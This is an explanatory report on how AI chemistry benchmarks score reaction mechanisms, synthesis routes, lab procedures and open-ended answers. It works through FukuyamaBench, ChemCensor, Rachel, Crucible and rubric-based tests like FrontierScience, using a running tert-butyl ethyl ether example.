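Showing the models three solved mechanisms for similar reactions raised Gemini's score to 69.9 and GPT-5.5's to 65.0. Randomly chosen examples barely changed GPT-5's score, so the gain comes from the similarity of the reactions rather than from a better understanding of the format.

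Xu and Zhang also classified the errors of the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Invalid or inconsistent structures made up 35.4% of the errors, and skipped steps another 20.8%. In one case, the model's five-step mechanism led from a nitrogen-containing compound to the correct alkene, but had a negatively charged carbon where the reference has a positively charged one.

### FukuyamaBench and its checkpoints

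Textbooks and language models often leave out obvious steps. FukuyamaBench, which Dang and colleagues released in July 2026, is designed to allow this. Its 319 problems come from a workbook by the Society of Synthetic Organic Chemistry, Japan, and contain 1,997 steps in total. Set A has 78 fundamental problems, Set B has 131 at about graduate level, and Set C has 110 that the workbook's editors collected from research laboratories.

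Gemini 3 Pro converted the workbook's drawings into text correctly for 63 problems in Set A, 76 in Set B and 34 in Set C, and experts corrected its errors. The experts then used RDKit to confirm that every step conserves atoms and electrons, and checked the atom maps that another program had produced.

A model doesn't have to reproduce every step, only the checkpoints, which Dang and colleagues define with three rules:

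- Any step that makes or breaks a bond between carbon and another carbon, nitrogen, oxygen or a halogen produces a checkpoint.
- A change from one class of compound to another, such as alcohol to ether, also produces one.
- Consecutive proton gains and losses collapse into a single checkpoint, unless the acidity of the mixture changes.

When several steps give forms of an intermediate that differ only in their number of protons, any of these forms counts. For the ether, the tert-butyl cation is a checkpoint because isobutene has become a different class of species. The protonated ether and the ether differ by one proton, so they count as one checkpoint, and the answer that merged the last two steps passes. An answer that skipped the cation and had ethanol add directly to the double bond would fail, which seems right because the cation explains why the oxygen ends up on the crowded carbon.

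The benchmark has three tasks. In the easiest, the model gets the current intermediate and the conditions and predicts the next structure. In the second, it gets the starting materials, conditions and final product and fills in the intermediates. In the hardest, it must predict both the intermediates and the product.

Models can give a different answer each time, so Dang and colleagues sample several answers per problem and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* randomly chosen answers is right. If *c* of *n* answers are right, then

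pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the chance that all *k* chosen answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice. There are C(8, 3) = 56 ways to pick three answers, and C(6, 3) = 20 of them contain only wrong ones, so pass@3 is 1 − 20/56 = 0.64. For the same problem pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@8 is 1. The benchmark averages these values over all problems. A high pass@8 is useful to a chemist who can recognise the right mechanism among eight, and much less useful to a student who can't.

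This table gives the percentage of correct answers on a single attempt. For the second and third tasks, a correct answer has to match the whole pathway.

| Task | Model | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next structure only | Gemini 3 Pro | 49.8 | 42.9 | 32.7 |
| | GPT-5 | 34.5 | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| Intermediates, with the product given | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.9 | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| | GPT-5 | 21.8 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
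| Intermediates and product | Gemini 3 Pro | 22.3 | 7.8 | 1.0 |
| | GPT-5 | 10.0 | 4.3 | 0.9 |

Dang and colleagues write that all models fall below 5% on Set B, but in their own tables Gemini reached 13.7% on that set with eight attempts on the hardest task. Under the same conditions, it reached 39.7% on Set A and 1.8% on Set C.

Gemini's score for single steps falls by about a third from Set A to Set C, while its score for whole pathways with the product given falls by nine-tenths. One wrong structure makes the whole pathway wrong, and longer or more unusual mechanisms leave more room for error. For example, Gemini got 35.4% of elimination steps right when given the correct preceding structure, but only 1.5% when it had to work out that structure itself and also predict the product.

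GPT-5.5 scores almost twice as high as GPT-5 on oMeBench, so models newer than those tested on FukuyamaBench would probably do better there too. Gemini's lead over GPT-5 also needs some caution, because Gemini 3 Pro drafted the text of the reference mechanisms and the list of checkpoints. Experts corrected both, but the structures in the key may still be written in a way that favors Gemini.

A specialist model can do well on familiar reactions and badly on FukuyamaBench. FlowER found the right pathway for 88.8% of its own test reactions but matched only 5.1% of those in FukuyamaBench's Set A on the hardest task. The two tests use different scoring rules for pathways, but they also contain different kinds of reactions. Pericyclic steps make up about a tenth of FukuyamaBench and less than 0.1% of the FlowER data.

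Dang and colleagues also trained a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B, on worked mechanisms, which raised its score on the hardest task in Set A from 6.9% to 8.3%. Partway through training, the model got 59% of checkpoints right but matched fewer complete pathways than it had before training, because it wrote too many intermediate steps. Checkpoint grading therefore allows for missing steps but not extra ones, whereas oMeS ignores extra steps.

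### When a different pathway is also right

All of these scores treat the reference as the only acceptable pathway. Under the IUPAC definition, however, several mechanisms can fit the evidence, so a model that proposes a sound alternative can score zero. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching may give such answers too little credit. Joung and colleagues point out that the same starting materials can give several valid products, but their test data count only one as correct, so even a perfect model could not score 100% on its first guess.

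A model's pathway can also be better than the reference. Zhang and colleagues trained a model that matched the reference pathway exactly for 36.4% of 110 reactions of unfamiliar types. For one reaction, experts judged the model's pathway more reasonable than the reference. For another, a model used as a judge rated both pathways as logical, but human experts preferred the trained model's. The references in this test are also predictions, which the team inferred by applying 676 expert-written reaction templates to reported reactions.

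*Mechanistic Reaction Prediction via Discrete Flow Matching on Graph-Structured Electron Occupation* (2026) gives another example, a prediction that the answer key marks wrong but a model judge called plausible. The molecule contains a ring with two nitrogen atoms, either of which could attack. These examples show that good answers can lose marks, but not how often.

Partial credit and checkpoints solve only part of this problem. They help when an answer follows the reference pathway in fewer steps or with slightly different structures. An answer that goes through different intermediates still gets no credit for them.

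Small differences in presentation can affect the grade. One FukuyamaBench problem is a Hofmann rearrangement, a textbook reaction that converts an amide into an amine with one carbon fewer. GPT-5's best attempt had the right general idea, but it listed extra water, hydroxide and chloride alongside the intermediates, and it added hydroxide to one intermediate where the reference adds water. Hydroxide is normally present in this reaction, so a chemist might well have accepted the step, but the answer missed the later checkpoints.

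The same problem also shows the opposite error. The model that Dang and colleagues trained got credit for the first checkpoint with a faulty explanation. It wrote that the amide's nitrogen attacks the oxygen of hypochlorite and expels chloride, which would leave an oxygen on the nitrogen, but it then wrote a structure with a chlorine there. It got credit because the structure is correct and the checkpoint compares only structures. The arrow format of Neukomm and colleagues would prevent this mismatch, because the software draws the product from the arrows.

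Quantum-chemical calculations can check a proposed step without a reference pathway. *TSBench* (Xu and Zhu, 2026) gives a model the reactant and product of one elementary step and asks it to build the transition state in three dimensions. A program adjusts the proposed structure, tests whether it sits at the top of an energy barrier, and then follows the path downhill on both sides. The proposal passes only if one side leads to the reactant and the other to the product. Any structure that meets these conditions counts, even if no chemist has thought of it before.

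Xu and Zhu tested seven models on 78 reactions. The models succeeded in 50.4% of the 546 trials at first, and in 66.8% after two rounds of feedback and revision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 89.5% on the simplest reactions, but no model got above 53% on the most complex. Of the 181 trials that still failed after revision, 131 ended with a path that connected the wrong molecules. Most successful revisions followed feedback that called for a different mechanism rather than a small adjustment to the structure.

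The method is much narrower than a reference comparison. It covers only single steps, and Xu and Zhu leave solvents, catalysts and multi-step mechanisms to future versions. They also kept only reactions that their fast, approximate calculations could handle. A valid transition state shows that a step is possible, but not that it is faster than competing steps. Answer A's attack on tert-butyl bromide might well have a valid transition state, although elimination is much faster.

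## How are synthesis routes and lab procedures graded when many are valid?

A synthesis question specifies only the target, whereas a mechanism question usually specifies the product and often the starting materials. The chemist chooses the starting materials, the reactions, their order and the conditions for each, so two good answers may share none of these. Even a molecule as small as tert-butyl ethyl ether, which has six carbons, has at least three workable preparations.

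### One recorded answer per molecule

The most common tests cover a single backward step, in which the model gets a product and names the molecules that would react to form it, usually as a ranked list. Top-*k* accuracy is the share of products for which one of the first *k* entries exactly matches the recorded starting materials. The score depends heavily on *k*. *ChemiRise* (2021), which describes a data-driven synthesis planner, reports top-1, top-10 and top-50 accuracies of 43.8%, 78.3% and 90.5%.

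The best-known test set is USPTO-50K, a collection of reactions from US patents. Nearly all of its roughly 5,000 test products have a single recorded set of starting materials. *RETROSPECT* (Pappala, Sathyanarayana and colleagues, 2026) ranked the recorded starting materials first for 59.4% of 5,007 test products by training a second model to re-order about 111 candidates per product.

The other 40.6% of first guesses may include valid answers. If the recorded pair for the ether were answer B's, answer C would get no credit. Neither would answer B with iodoethane instead of bromoethane, though that should also work. A larger *k* gives the model more chances to list the recorded pair, but the alternatives still get no credit.

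*When Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Zagribelnyy, Ilin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from USPTO-50K in which the recorded reaction is a Stille coupling, where a palladium catalyst joins a fragment carrying tin to one carrying a halogen, here bromine. A planning program also suggested the same coupling with chlorine, which top-*k* accuracy counts as an error. But the patent that the recorded reaction comes from also contains a chlorine version, on a molecule that differs from the target only in having a methoxy group where the target has fluorine.

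Tran, Roh and Coley (2026), in *Quantifying the Failure Modes of Current One-step Retrosynthesis Models*, estimated how much of the shortfall comes from near misses like this one. They trained five specialised models on three reaction collections, then marked the answers more leniently. Accepting any answer that divided the product in the right place, whatever its leaving groups, raised top-10 accuracy by 12–15%. Ignoring errors in the molecules' three-dimensional arrangement added 2–3%.

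Lenient marking can also reward bad answers. Answers A and C both form the bond between the oxygen and the tert-butyl group, so a grader who looked only at that bond would treat them alike, even though A mostly gives isobutene. Tran and colleagues accept that the choice of leaving group decides whether a reaction works. They recommend several lenient scores alongside exact match, but these all still use the published answer as the reference, because it is the only one that somebody has carried out. An unrecorded alternative may be just as good or may fail completely, and the database contains no evidence either way.

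The patents are also a skewed sample. According to *Rethinking NLP for Chemistry*, they omit many basic transformations, and models trained only on them score high on benchmarks but do badly on simple reactions that drug-makers need.

### Scoring a step by its precedents

Zagribelnyy and colleagues propose a different measure, ChemCensor, which gives a step credit if chemists have already done the same kind of reaction on a similar molecule. It imitates a chemist who searches a reaction database before committing to a step. The database here holds 1.4 million reactions from US patents dated 1976 to 2016. ChemCensor scores a step as follows:

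1. It uses atom mapping to find the reaction centre, the atoms whose bonds change.
2. It marks out larger and larger regions around the centre. The smallest takes in atoms one bond away, and the fourth reaches atoms four bonds away.
3. It lists the functional groups elsewhere in the molecules that have to survive the reaction. A functional group is a small set of atoms with its own typical reactivity, such as the OH of an alcohol, and ChemCensor recognises 516 of them.
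4. It finds the largest region that occurs in the database and whose recorded examples cover all of these bystander groups.

A step scores from 1 to 4 depending on the size of that region, and an exact match with a stored reaction can earn a 5. A step with no supporting precedent scores 0.

Answers A and B show why the surroundings matter. In both, an oxygen replaces a bromine on a carbon. Even the smallest region includes that carbon's neighbours, so ChemCensor can distinguish A's tertiary carbon from B's primary one. A should score 0 if no patent records such a replacement at a tertiary carbon. But A might get a low positive score if the patents contain a similar-looking reaction that works for some special reason.

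ChemCensor can wrongly reject or accept a reaction because it relies on precedent in patents. A sound reaction that no patent records gets 0. ChemCensor also pools the bystander groups from all the examples of a reaction centre, so a molecule with two sensitive groups can pass because a reaction in one patent tolerated the first and a reaction in another tolerated the second, even if nobody has tried them together. The models propose only starting materials, so the score doesn't cover solvent, temperature or yield. Tran and colleagues class ChemCensor among the "coarse approximations of experimental feasibility".

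The same team built a new test set, URSA-expert-2026, from molecules that no model could have seen. A generative program designed its 100 molecules as possible drugs. Expert chemists then confirmed that each looked makeable by writing out a theoretical route from purchasable materials, with references for the reactions. Each language model answered 15 times per molecule without tools. The headline figure takes a model's best score for each molecule and averages it over all the molecules:

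average best score = (1/*N*) × Σₜ maxᵣ CC(*t*, *r*)

Here *N* is the number of molecules, *t* is a molecule, *r* is one of the model's proposals for it, and CC is the ChemCensor score.

| Model | USPTO-50K | URSA-expert-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RetroDFM-R (chemistry specialist) | 4.35 | 1.52 |
| NatureLM (science specialist) | 3.99 | 1.57 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.37 | 1.45 |
| GPT 5.2 | 2.04 | 0.85 |
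| DeepSeek 3.2 | 1.14 | 0.39 |

Every model in the table lost more than half its score on the new molecules. In *From Exact Match Dogma to Chemical Plausibility*, a conference abstract from the same company, Lin, Vendin and colleagues attribute the drop to data leakage, meaning that the models had seen the USPTO-50K reactions in training. That is probably part of the explanation, but USPTO-50K also comes from the same patents as ChemCensor's database, so a model that gives the recorded answer can earn a 5 by exact match. A 5 is probably out of reach on the URSA molecules, however good the chemistry, because they are new. The new molecules may also be harder, and the scores alone can't separate these causes.

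The best score also doesn't show how varied a model's suggestions are. On USPTO-50K, only 8% of RetroDFM-R's proposals were both valid and distinct, so it gave nearly the same answer all 15 times. A second measure averages the scores of the first *k* distinct proposals, counting missing ones as zero. For example, a model with only two distinct proposals, scored 4 and 3, gets (4 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 1.4 at *k* = 5. On this measure Claude 4.5 Sonnet (1.15) beat RetroDFM-R (0.94), and a chemist looking for options would probably agree with that ranking.

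Zagribelnyy and colleagues work for Insilico Medicine, a drug-discovery company that also trains retrosynthesis models, so they have an interest in how such models are evaluated. However, they left models trained on ChemCensor-approved reactions out of their main comparison, because testing those models with ChemCensor would be circular. They also found that older specialised planners generally produced more plausible steps than language models, at lower cost.

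### From single steps to whole routes

Good single steps don't guarantee a good route. *Models Matter* (2023) showed no direct relationship between a model's single-step accuracy and its success at finding complete routes. One reason is that a sensible first cut can leave a fragment that is very hard to make. The risk of failure also grows with each step. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of working, all ten work only about 35% of the time.

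Since many routes can be valid, some researchers ask chemists to grade them. In *ChemiRise*, an A means a laboratory could follow the route directly or with minor adjustments, and a B means the strategy is reasonable but needs major changes. In *Trustworthy Retrosynthesis* (2025), expert chemists graded every reaction as "Safe bet", "Worthwhile", "Rather not" or "Nonsense", and each route received the grade of its worst step.

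Grading a route by its worst step is harsh on long routes, but nine good reactions are of little use if the tenth fails. Zagribelnyy and colleagues instead define ChemCensor's route score as the proportion of steps that pass, weighted by their scores. A ten-step route with one impossible reaction could keep most of its credit under this score, but would be rated Nonsense under the chemists' rule. The worst step better reflects what happens in the lab, though an average is more useful for comparing two unfinished ideas.

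Chemists can't grade thousands of routes, so *Trustworthy Retrosynthesis* also builds automatic scorers. Two were trained on Pistachio, a commercial reaction collection, and a third uses it for reference reactions. The planner uses the scores to discard doubtful steps, and the chemists' grades show whether this leaves more Safe bets and less Nonsense. This check matters because a scorer trained on recorded reactions may learn only what a typical recorded reaction looks like.

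*SureRoute* (2026) separately reports how often a system's five suggestions include an expert-validated reference and whether an expert chemist found reliability risks in the system's top suggestion. A system could do well on the first measure even if its top suggestion is bad.

For whole routes, *URSA* (Zagribelnyy, Ilin and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can help with high-level strategy but solve planning tasks less reliably than specialised software. The test again used new molecules without published routes.

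### Rachel and what closure means

A later system got much better results from a language model, though on a different measure. *Rachel* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a software environment in which GPT-5.5 plans a route one step at a time. The model proposes a reaction, and Rachel applies it to the stored structures, checks the resulting molecules and records the outcome. GPT-5.5 decides whether to accept the step, when to change the overall plan and when to stop.

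The team measured "strict closure" after planning ended. They froze each route and looked up every starting material in PubChem, a public database of chemicals. A route closed if it was complete and every starting material had both a PubChem entry and a vendor listing. Certain reagents that chemists prepare on the spot could pass if their own ingredients met the same test. The model did not see this check while planning.

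The targets were 120 molecules from PaRoutes, a benchmark of patent routes, and 25 difficult molecules in a second set, RF25. Of the RF25 molecules, 24 came from studies published after GPT-5.5's stated knowledge cutoff, so the model is unlikely to have seen their published routes.

| Planner | PaRoutes targets closed (of 120) | RF25 targets closed (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Rachel | 111 | 24 |
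| GPT-5.5 without Rachel | 95 | 15 |
| AOT* (language model with tree search) | 95 | 14 |
| SyntheLite (language model with reaction templates) | 83 | 6 |
| Fixed policies in Rachel | 6–15 | |

The fixed policies replaced GPT-5.5's decisions with simple rules. One always chose the cut that simplified the molecule most, another chose the cut with the highest heuristic score, and the third chose at random among cuts that passed Rachel's checks. These rules found an acceptable move at 96% of their decision points but rarely reached purchasable materials. Choosing well between acceptable moves therefore matters a lot, and GPT-5.5 does it far better than these rules. However, the rules are a weak baseline because they pick one move at a time, whereas an ordinary planner explores many branches before choosing one. GPT-5.5's result without Rachel also suggests that the model supplies most of the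 ability on the patent targets, while Rachel's support matters more on the difficult ones. Removing parts of that support, such as the persistent plan or the detailed feedback, cut closure on RF25 from 24 to between 2 and 18.

Closure shows that the planner can take a molecule apart until only catalogue chemicals remain, but not that the reactions work. Answer A would pass easily, because tert-butyl bromide and sodium ethoxide are both on sale and one step connects them to the ether on paper. A sound route could fail because one of its starting materials lacks a vendor listing. Li, Jiang and colleagues write that closure does not establish that a route is feasible or confirm that its starting materials can be procured, and they did not make any of the molecules.

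The team ran a rough check on the chemistry. Two reaction-prediction programs each predicted a step's product from its starting materials, and the step had support if both ranked the planned product in their top ten. The team compared routes for the 58 PaRoutes targets that all four language-model planners had closed. Rachel's routes had support for 57.4% of their steps, compared with 71.7% for the reference routes from patents. More than a quarter of the published steps failed the check, so a failure doesn't prove that a step is bad. But the 14-point gap suggests that Rachel's routes contain more doubtful steps than the published ones.

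On RF25, only 67 of 308 steps (21.8%) had support. The proposed chemistry may be poor, or the programs may not cover such unusual molecules well. Two language models also rated the PaRoutes routes without being told which planner had produced them, and both gave Rachel the highest average. Human experts have not yet reviewed the RF25 routes.

### Grading the procedure

A closed route still leaves out most of what a chemist needs at the bench. A grader first checks that the protocol is complete, from the amounts to the purification. Its parts must also be consistent, so the amounts should match the intended ratio, the volumes should fit the vessel, and the work-up should be able to separate the product from the likely by-products. An experienced grader also looks for hazards. *ChemTriage* (2026) examines whether language models can review synthesis plans for feasibility and safety before anyone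 runs them.

*Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this grading. Its 1,078 tasks come from 18 published datasets and cover chemical research from molecular design to product analysis. The models work as agents with 75 chemistry tools, and a program marks the results they submit. In the 100 protocol tasks, an agent converts a written procedure into a structured record of components, amounts, conditions and work-up. The program compares this record with the reference field by field and averages the results.

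For fields that hold lists, it uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the agent's entries that are right) and recall (the share of the reference's entries that the agent found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference names four components and the agent lists five, three of them correct, then precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.67. Extra and missing entries both lower the score, which suits a protocol because an unnecessary reagent can do as much harm as a forgotten one.

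Models scored between 0.629 and 0.715 on these tasks, which were their highest scores and the closest together. The agent is given the procedure, so the tasks test careful reading more than planning. Agents can also try their protocols on simulators of laboratory robots, which check whether the containers, volumes and pipetting steps are feasible. The simulators don't model the reactions themselves, so a robot could carry out answer A's procedure without error and still produce mostly the wrong products.

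Scores fell when the agents had to propose the chemistry themselves. For retrosynthesis, an agent submitted up to ten routes and earned credit only if one matched the patent's route, which is top-*k* accuracy applied to whole routes. The best model succeeded on 31% of targets. The two DeepSeek models lost more credit for not matching the patent than for proposing unusable routes, so their scores probably understate how often they found a workable route. When the agents proposed reagents, solvents and a temperature, the best model matched the reference 45% of the time, with up to ten attempts.

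Liu and colleagues tested 14 models. GLM-5.3 had the highest overall score, 0.545, which fell to 0.239 without tools. They did not test the leading Claude, Gemini or GPT-5 models, so stronger agents might do considerably better.

### Comparing predictions with measurements

Some of Crucible's tasks avoid the problem of multiple valid answers by grading against measured results. In 50 tasks the agent predicted a reaction's yield, the percentage of the theoretical maximum that the chemists obtained. A prediction within 10 percentage points of the measured yield counted as correct. The best model got 26% of these tasks right, no better than a program that gives the same number every time.

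The models were worst at predicting when reactions would fail. For reactions with yields below 20%, only one of their 140 predictions was close enough. One reaction mixture contained an isoxazole additive. GLM-5.3's reasoning included the possibility that the additive might disable the palladium catalyst, but described this as "speculative", and the model predicted a yield of 80%. The measured yield was 0.5%. In hindsight, the rejected explanation looks right, but a grader who read only the reasoning could easily have found the optimistic answer more sensible.

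Another set of tasks lets the agent learn from results. The agent chooses reaction conditions, receives the yield that chemists once measured for them, and chooses again until its budget runs out. Its score is

(*y* − *y*ᵣ) / (*y*ₘ − *y*ᵣ)

where *y* is the best yield it found, *y*ᵣ is the best yield expected from the same number of random choices, and *y*ₘ is the highest yield available. If random choice would reach 60%, the maximum is 90% and the agent finds 75%, it scores 0.5. Agents that do worse than random choice get 0.

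The best average was 0.464, from Ling-3.0-Flash, which ranked twelfth of the 14 models overall. Many of the tasks involved Suzuki couplings, which join two carbon fragments using palladium and a ligand, a molecule that binds to the metal and tunes its behaviour. The simple ligand triphenylphosphine gave the highest average yield in most of these tasks. The three top-ranked models did worse because they started with the more elaborate ligands XPhos and SPhos and rarely tried triphenylphosphine. A chemist might well have started with those ligands too, but in these reactions the models' general expectations led to lower yields.

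Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026), in *onepot-Bench 0*, tested models on unpublished results from the automated laboratory run by their company, onepot AI, so no model could have read them. The team chose 80 reactions from each of eight common classes. Half of the reactions had worked. A model received the starting materials, the target and the conditions (including catalyst, solvent, temperature and time) and predicted whether the reaction had produced enough of the target. Predicting success every time would score 50%.

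Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 65%, while GPT-5.6 Sol got 52%. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, scored 76% after training on the company's own data and beat every language model in seven of the eight classes. The comparison is a little unfair to the language models, which had no such training, but it shows that the reaction data contain a pattern they had not learned. Most models outside the Claude family predicted success too often, probably in part because papers and patents mostly describe reactions that worked.

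Longer reasoning didn't help. Opus 5 averaged 65% at its lowest effort setting and 62% at its highest. The models did have basic skills. Opus 5 scored 96% on 800 questions about single molecules, such as counting rings or estimating molecular weight.

The team also showed the models 95 pairs of Suzuki couplings in which only the catalyst differed, and asked which of the two had worked. No model did significantly better than chance. With 95 pairs the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the test could have missed a model that was slightly better than chance.

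Both studies compare predictions with experiments that chemists had already run. Neither had anyone carry out a synthesis that a model had planned from scratch, so they measure only part of what good planning requires. Chemists have to run a new plan to find out whether the molecule reacts like similar ones, how much product forms, and whether purification removes the by-products.

Answer B is a small example, because Pearson and Master Organic Chemistry disagree about how well it works. A chemist could run the reaction and measure how much ether and ethene form. Damp solvent or old reagent can ruin a sound reaction, so a careful chemist would repeat a bad result before marking B wrong.

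## How do rubrics score an open-ended answer?

Chemists can run only a few of the reactions that models propose, so graders have to judge most long answers without testing them. To write a rubric, an expert lists what a good answer should contain and assigns points to each item. A grader then checks the answer against the list and adds up the points. An answer can therefore earn partial credit, and two answers with completely different wording can both score well.

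### Writing and applying the items

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes FrontierScience-Research, an OpenAI benchmark that grades answers with rubrics. Its public set has 60 problems, 20 of them in chemistry. Forty-five doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors wrote the problems to resemble pieces of real research that would take at least three to five hours. Each writer also supplied a full-credit solution and a 10-point rubric.

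The writers had to make each rubric item independent of the others and state exactly what earns credit, such as writing a particular equation. At least two other experts reviewed each problem and its rubric, and the team dropped any problem on which writer and reviewer couldn't agree. The writers also tested their drafts on OpenAI's own models and discarded or heavily changed any problem on which a model scored well, which makes the set harder for OpenAI's models than for others. The team calibrated the rubrics so that a successful solution would earn 7 or 8 points, and an answer passes if it earns at least 7.

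One chemistry problem concerns phthalocyanines, large ring-shaped molecules used as dyes, in which nitrogen atoms bridge four smaller units. It asks how altering those bridging nitrogens changes the nickel compound, and how chemists can do it. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) prints part of the rubric. One item covers a step that joins four units with the help of a thiolate, a sulfur reagent:

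| Credit | What the answer contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | A correct description of the step, and an explanation of how the size of the accompanying metal ion (potassium or caesium rather than sodium) affects whether the units stop at a group of four or close directly into the large ring |
| 0.5 | A mention of the step, without the factors that control the outcome |
| 0 | A wrong description, or one that leaves out critical details about that control |

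The two lower levels overlap. An answer that mentions the step but omits the metal ion fits both descriptions, so two careful graders could disagree by half a point. Even with expert review, it's hard to write levels so that every answer fits exactly one.

The grader is usually a model, because experts can't read thousands of long answers. OpenAI uses GPT-5, which receives the problem, the answer and the rubric, reasons about each item and returns a total. Its instructions require it to follow the rubric even where the rubric seems wrong. This makes the grading more consistent but prevents GPT-5 from deducting points for errors that no item covers. The guidelines allow a gap of at most half a point between human and model totals.

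### What the scores show

In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed an average of 25% of the problems over 30 runs, tying with the older GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the grader, so its own score should be treated with some caution. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* reports 18% for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 19% for GPT-5.1. Models did best on the chemistry problems. OpenAI has not yet tested human scientists on the set, so nobody knows what a good specialist would score.

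Scores have since risen a lot. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), an August report on an AI agent system of the same name, lists 33.9% for GPT-5.5, 38.0% for Meta's Muse Spark and 55.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Apodex reached 55.0% as a single agent and 63.3% as a team of agents. These scores are not directly comparable because OpenAI tested its models without web browsing, while the Apodex agents could use tools, and most of the other scores appear to come from the models' own developers. The list has no score for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.

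The pass mark also exaggerates small differences. Going from one agent to a team raised Apodex's average rubric total from 6.7 to 6.9 points, but its pass rate rose by 8.3 percentage points, or five more problems out of 60. When the average is close to 7, a few half points decide many of the passes, so the average total is worth reading alongside the pass rate.

### Scoring the path to an answer

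Other benchmarks use rubric-like scoring to examine the reasoning behind a final answer. SUPERChem, developed at Peking University, has 500 expert-written chemistry questions taken from non-public exams or adapted from the literature. Each question has a detailed solution with checkpoints, and a measure called Reasoning Path Fidelity compares the model's written reasoning with those checkpoints. GPT-5 answered 38.5% of the questions correctly, and second-year chemistry students answered 40.3% correctly.

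DeepSeek-V3.1-Think had similar accuracy but a lower path score. The university attributes this to shortcuts, but a model would also miss checkpoints if it took a different valid path or wrote down less of its reasoning. The checkpoints are more clearly useful for locating failures. The team looked for the first checkpoint each answer missed and found that the leading models struggled most with predicting product structures, working out mechanisms and relating structure to activity.

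*El Agente Quntur* (2026) applies a similar idea to quantum chemistry, where software calculates the properties of molecules. Its rubrics for 17 exercises follow the order of a real calculation, from the plan through the molecular geometry and input files to the extracted result. Graders record a reason for each deduction, so a reader can trace a wrong result to the stage where the error began.

ChemO, the benchmark introduced in *ChemLabs on ChemO* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2025), uses the theory exam of the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad, which has nine problems divided into 59 parts and worth 385 points. Where the exam asks for a drawing, the model writes SMILES instead. The team converted the official mark scheme into deductions, so each answer starts with full marks and loses points for errors and missing parts. Some official items give no points unless every part is right. To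 measure partial progress on these, a model judge also rates each answer's similarity to the reference from 0 to 1, and the team reports this rating separately.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.6 out of 100. It reached 93.6 when it received text descriptions of the drawings and worked within a system of several agents that checked each other's solutions. Xu and colleagues estimate that a gold medal would take about 75, based on results from the 2021 exam, which may have been easier or harder. A model can also lose marks for reasons other than its chemistry. On a problem about organic rearrangements, Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned 0.6 of 9 points from the original images and 6.5 when it also had the text descriptions, so most of its lost marks evidently came from misreading the pictures.

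### How ChemInsight awards depth points

A total can hide whether a model answered scattered easy questions or worked through a few hard problems to the end. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ChemInsight*, a benchmark released in November, try to separate the two. They wrote 203 questions, mainly on organic chemistry, and grouped them into 50 bundles. The scope score is the share of the 262 available points that a model earns. Only 23 "essence" bundles, whose linked questions get progressively harder, can also earn depth points:

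depth points = 2 × *s* × sin³(π*ω* / 2)

Here *s* is the number of points the model earned in the bundle, and *ω* is the bundle's completion rate, from 0 to 1. The cubed sine is small when the completion rate is low and reaches 1 when the bundle is complete. One published bundle, about gold-catalysed reactions, is worth 6 points. If *ω* is the share of those points the model earned, the scores are as follows.

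| Points earned out of 6 | Completion rate | Depth points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 12 |

A model that earns 3 points in each of two such bundles gets 4.2 depth points, while one that completes one bundle and fails the other gets 12, though both get the same scope points. Depth points reward getting several linked questions right, and many of those questions ask only for a product's structure, so this is a different quality from mechanistic depth. The formula also ignores which questions a model missed, so two models that earn equal points score the same even if one got the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong and the other did the reverse.

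Ten models earned between 11.6% and 27.8% of the scope points, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring highest. Human experts earned 36.3%. On depth, the models ranged from 2.1% to 10.7%, though the paper's text gives the lower end as 2.3%. Depth percentages are out of 524 points, twice the points in all 50 bundles, even though 27 bundles can't earn depth points, so a model with perfect answers would score below 100%.

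GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored nearly the same on scope (21.5% and 21.2%), but GPT-5 scored higher on depth (6.9% against 5.9%). Otherwise, scope and depth scores mostly rose together, and Hu and colleagues expect depth to distinguish models better once scope scores are higher. The models are at least a generation old. Questions that required SMILES accounted for about 82% of the variation in overall scores, so the benchmark partly measures how well a model writes structures as text.

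### Five items for one ether

Whether a rubric rewards the right answer depends on how its points combine. Suppose a chemist writes the rubric below for the question about how to prepare tert-butyl ethyl ether and why the method works. Each item is worth 2 points, and 7 points is a pass, as in FrontierScience. Answer A is the detailed procedure with the bromine on the wrong reactant, B is the one-line Williamson synthesis, and C adds ethanol to isobutene.

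| Item | Full credit (2) | Half credit (1) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Reagents that give mainly the ether | A suitable type of reaction with poorly chosen reagents | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mechanism | Which atom attacks, which bond forms and what leaves | The name of the mechanism | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Competing reactions | Why they do not take over | A relevant feature, unexplained | 0 | 1 | 0 |
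| Conditions | Solvent or catalyst, order of addition, temperature | At least one of these | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Isolation | Work-up and purification | One of the two | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **7** | **5** | **5** |

Answer A is the only one that passes, but its route gives mostly isobutene, which is the wrong product. Each of its marks is defensible. The Williamson synthesis is a suitable type of reaction, and A correctly describes how an SN2 step works. But A also earns 4 points for running and purifying the reaction. Those points should count only if the route works, but an additive rubric counts them regardless. Independent items are easier to grade, but the parts of a synthesis depend on each other.

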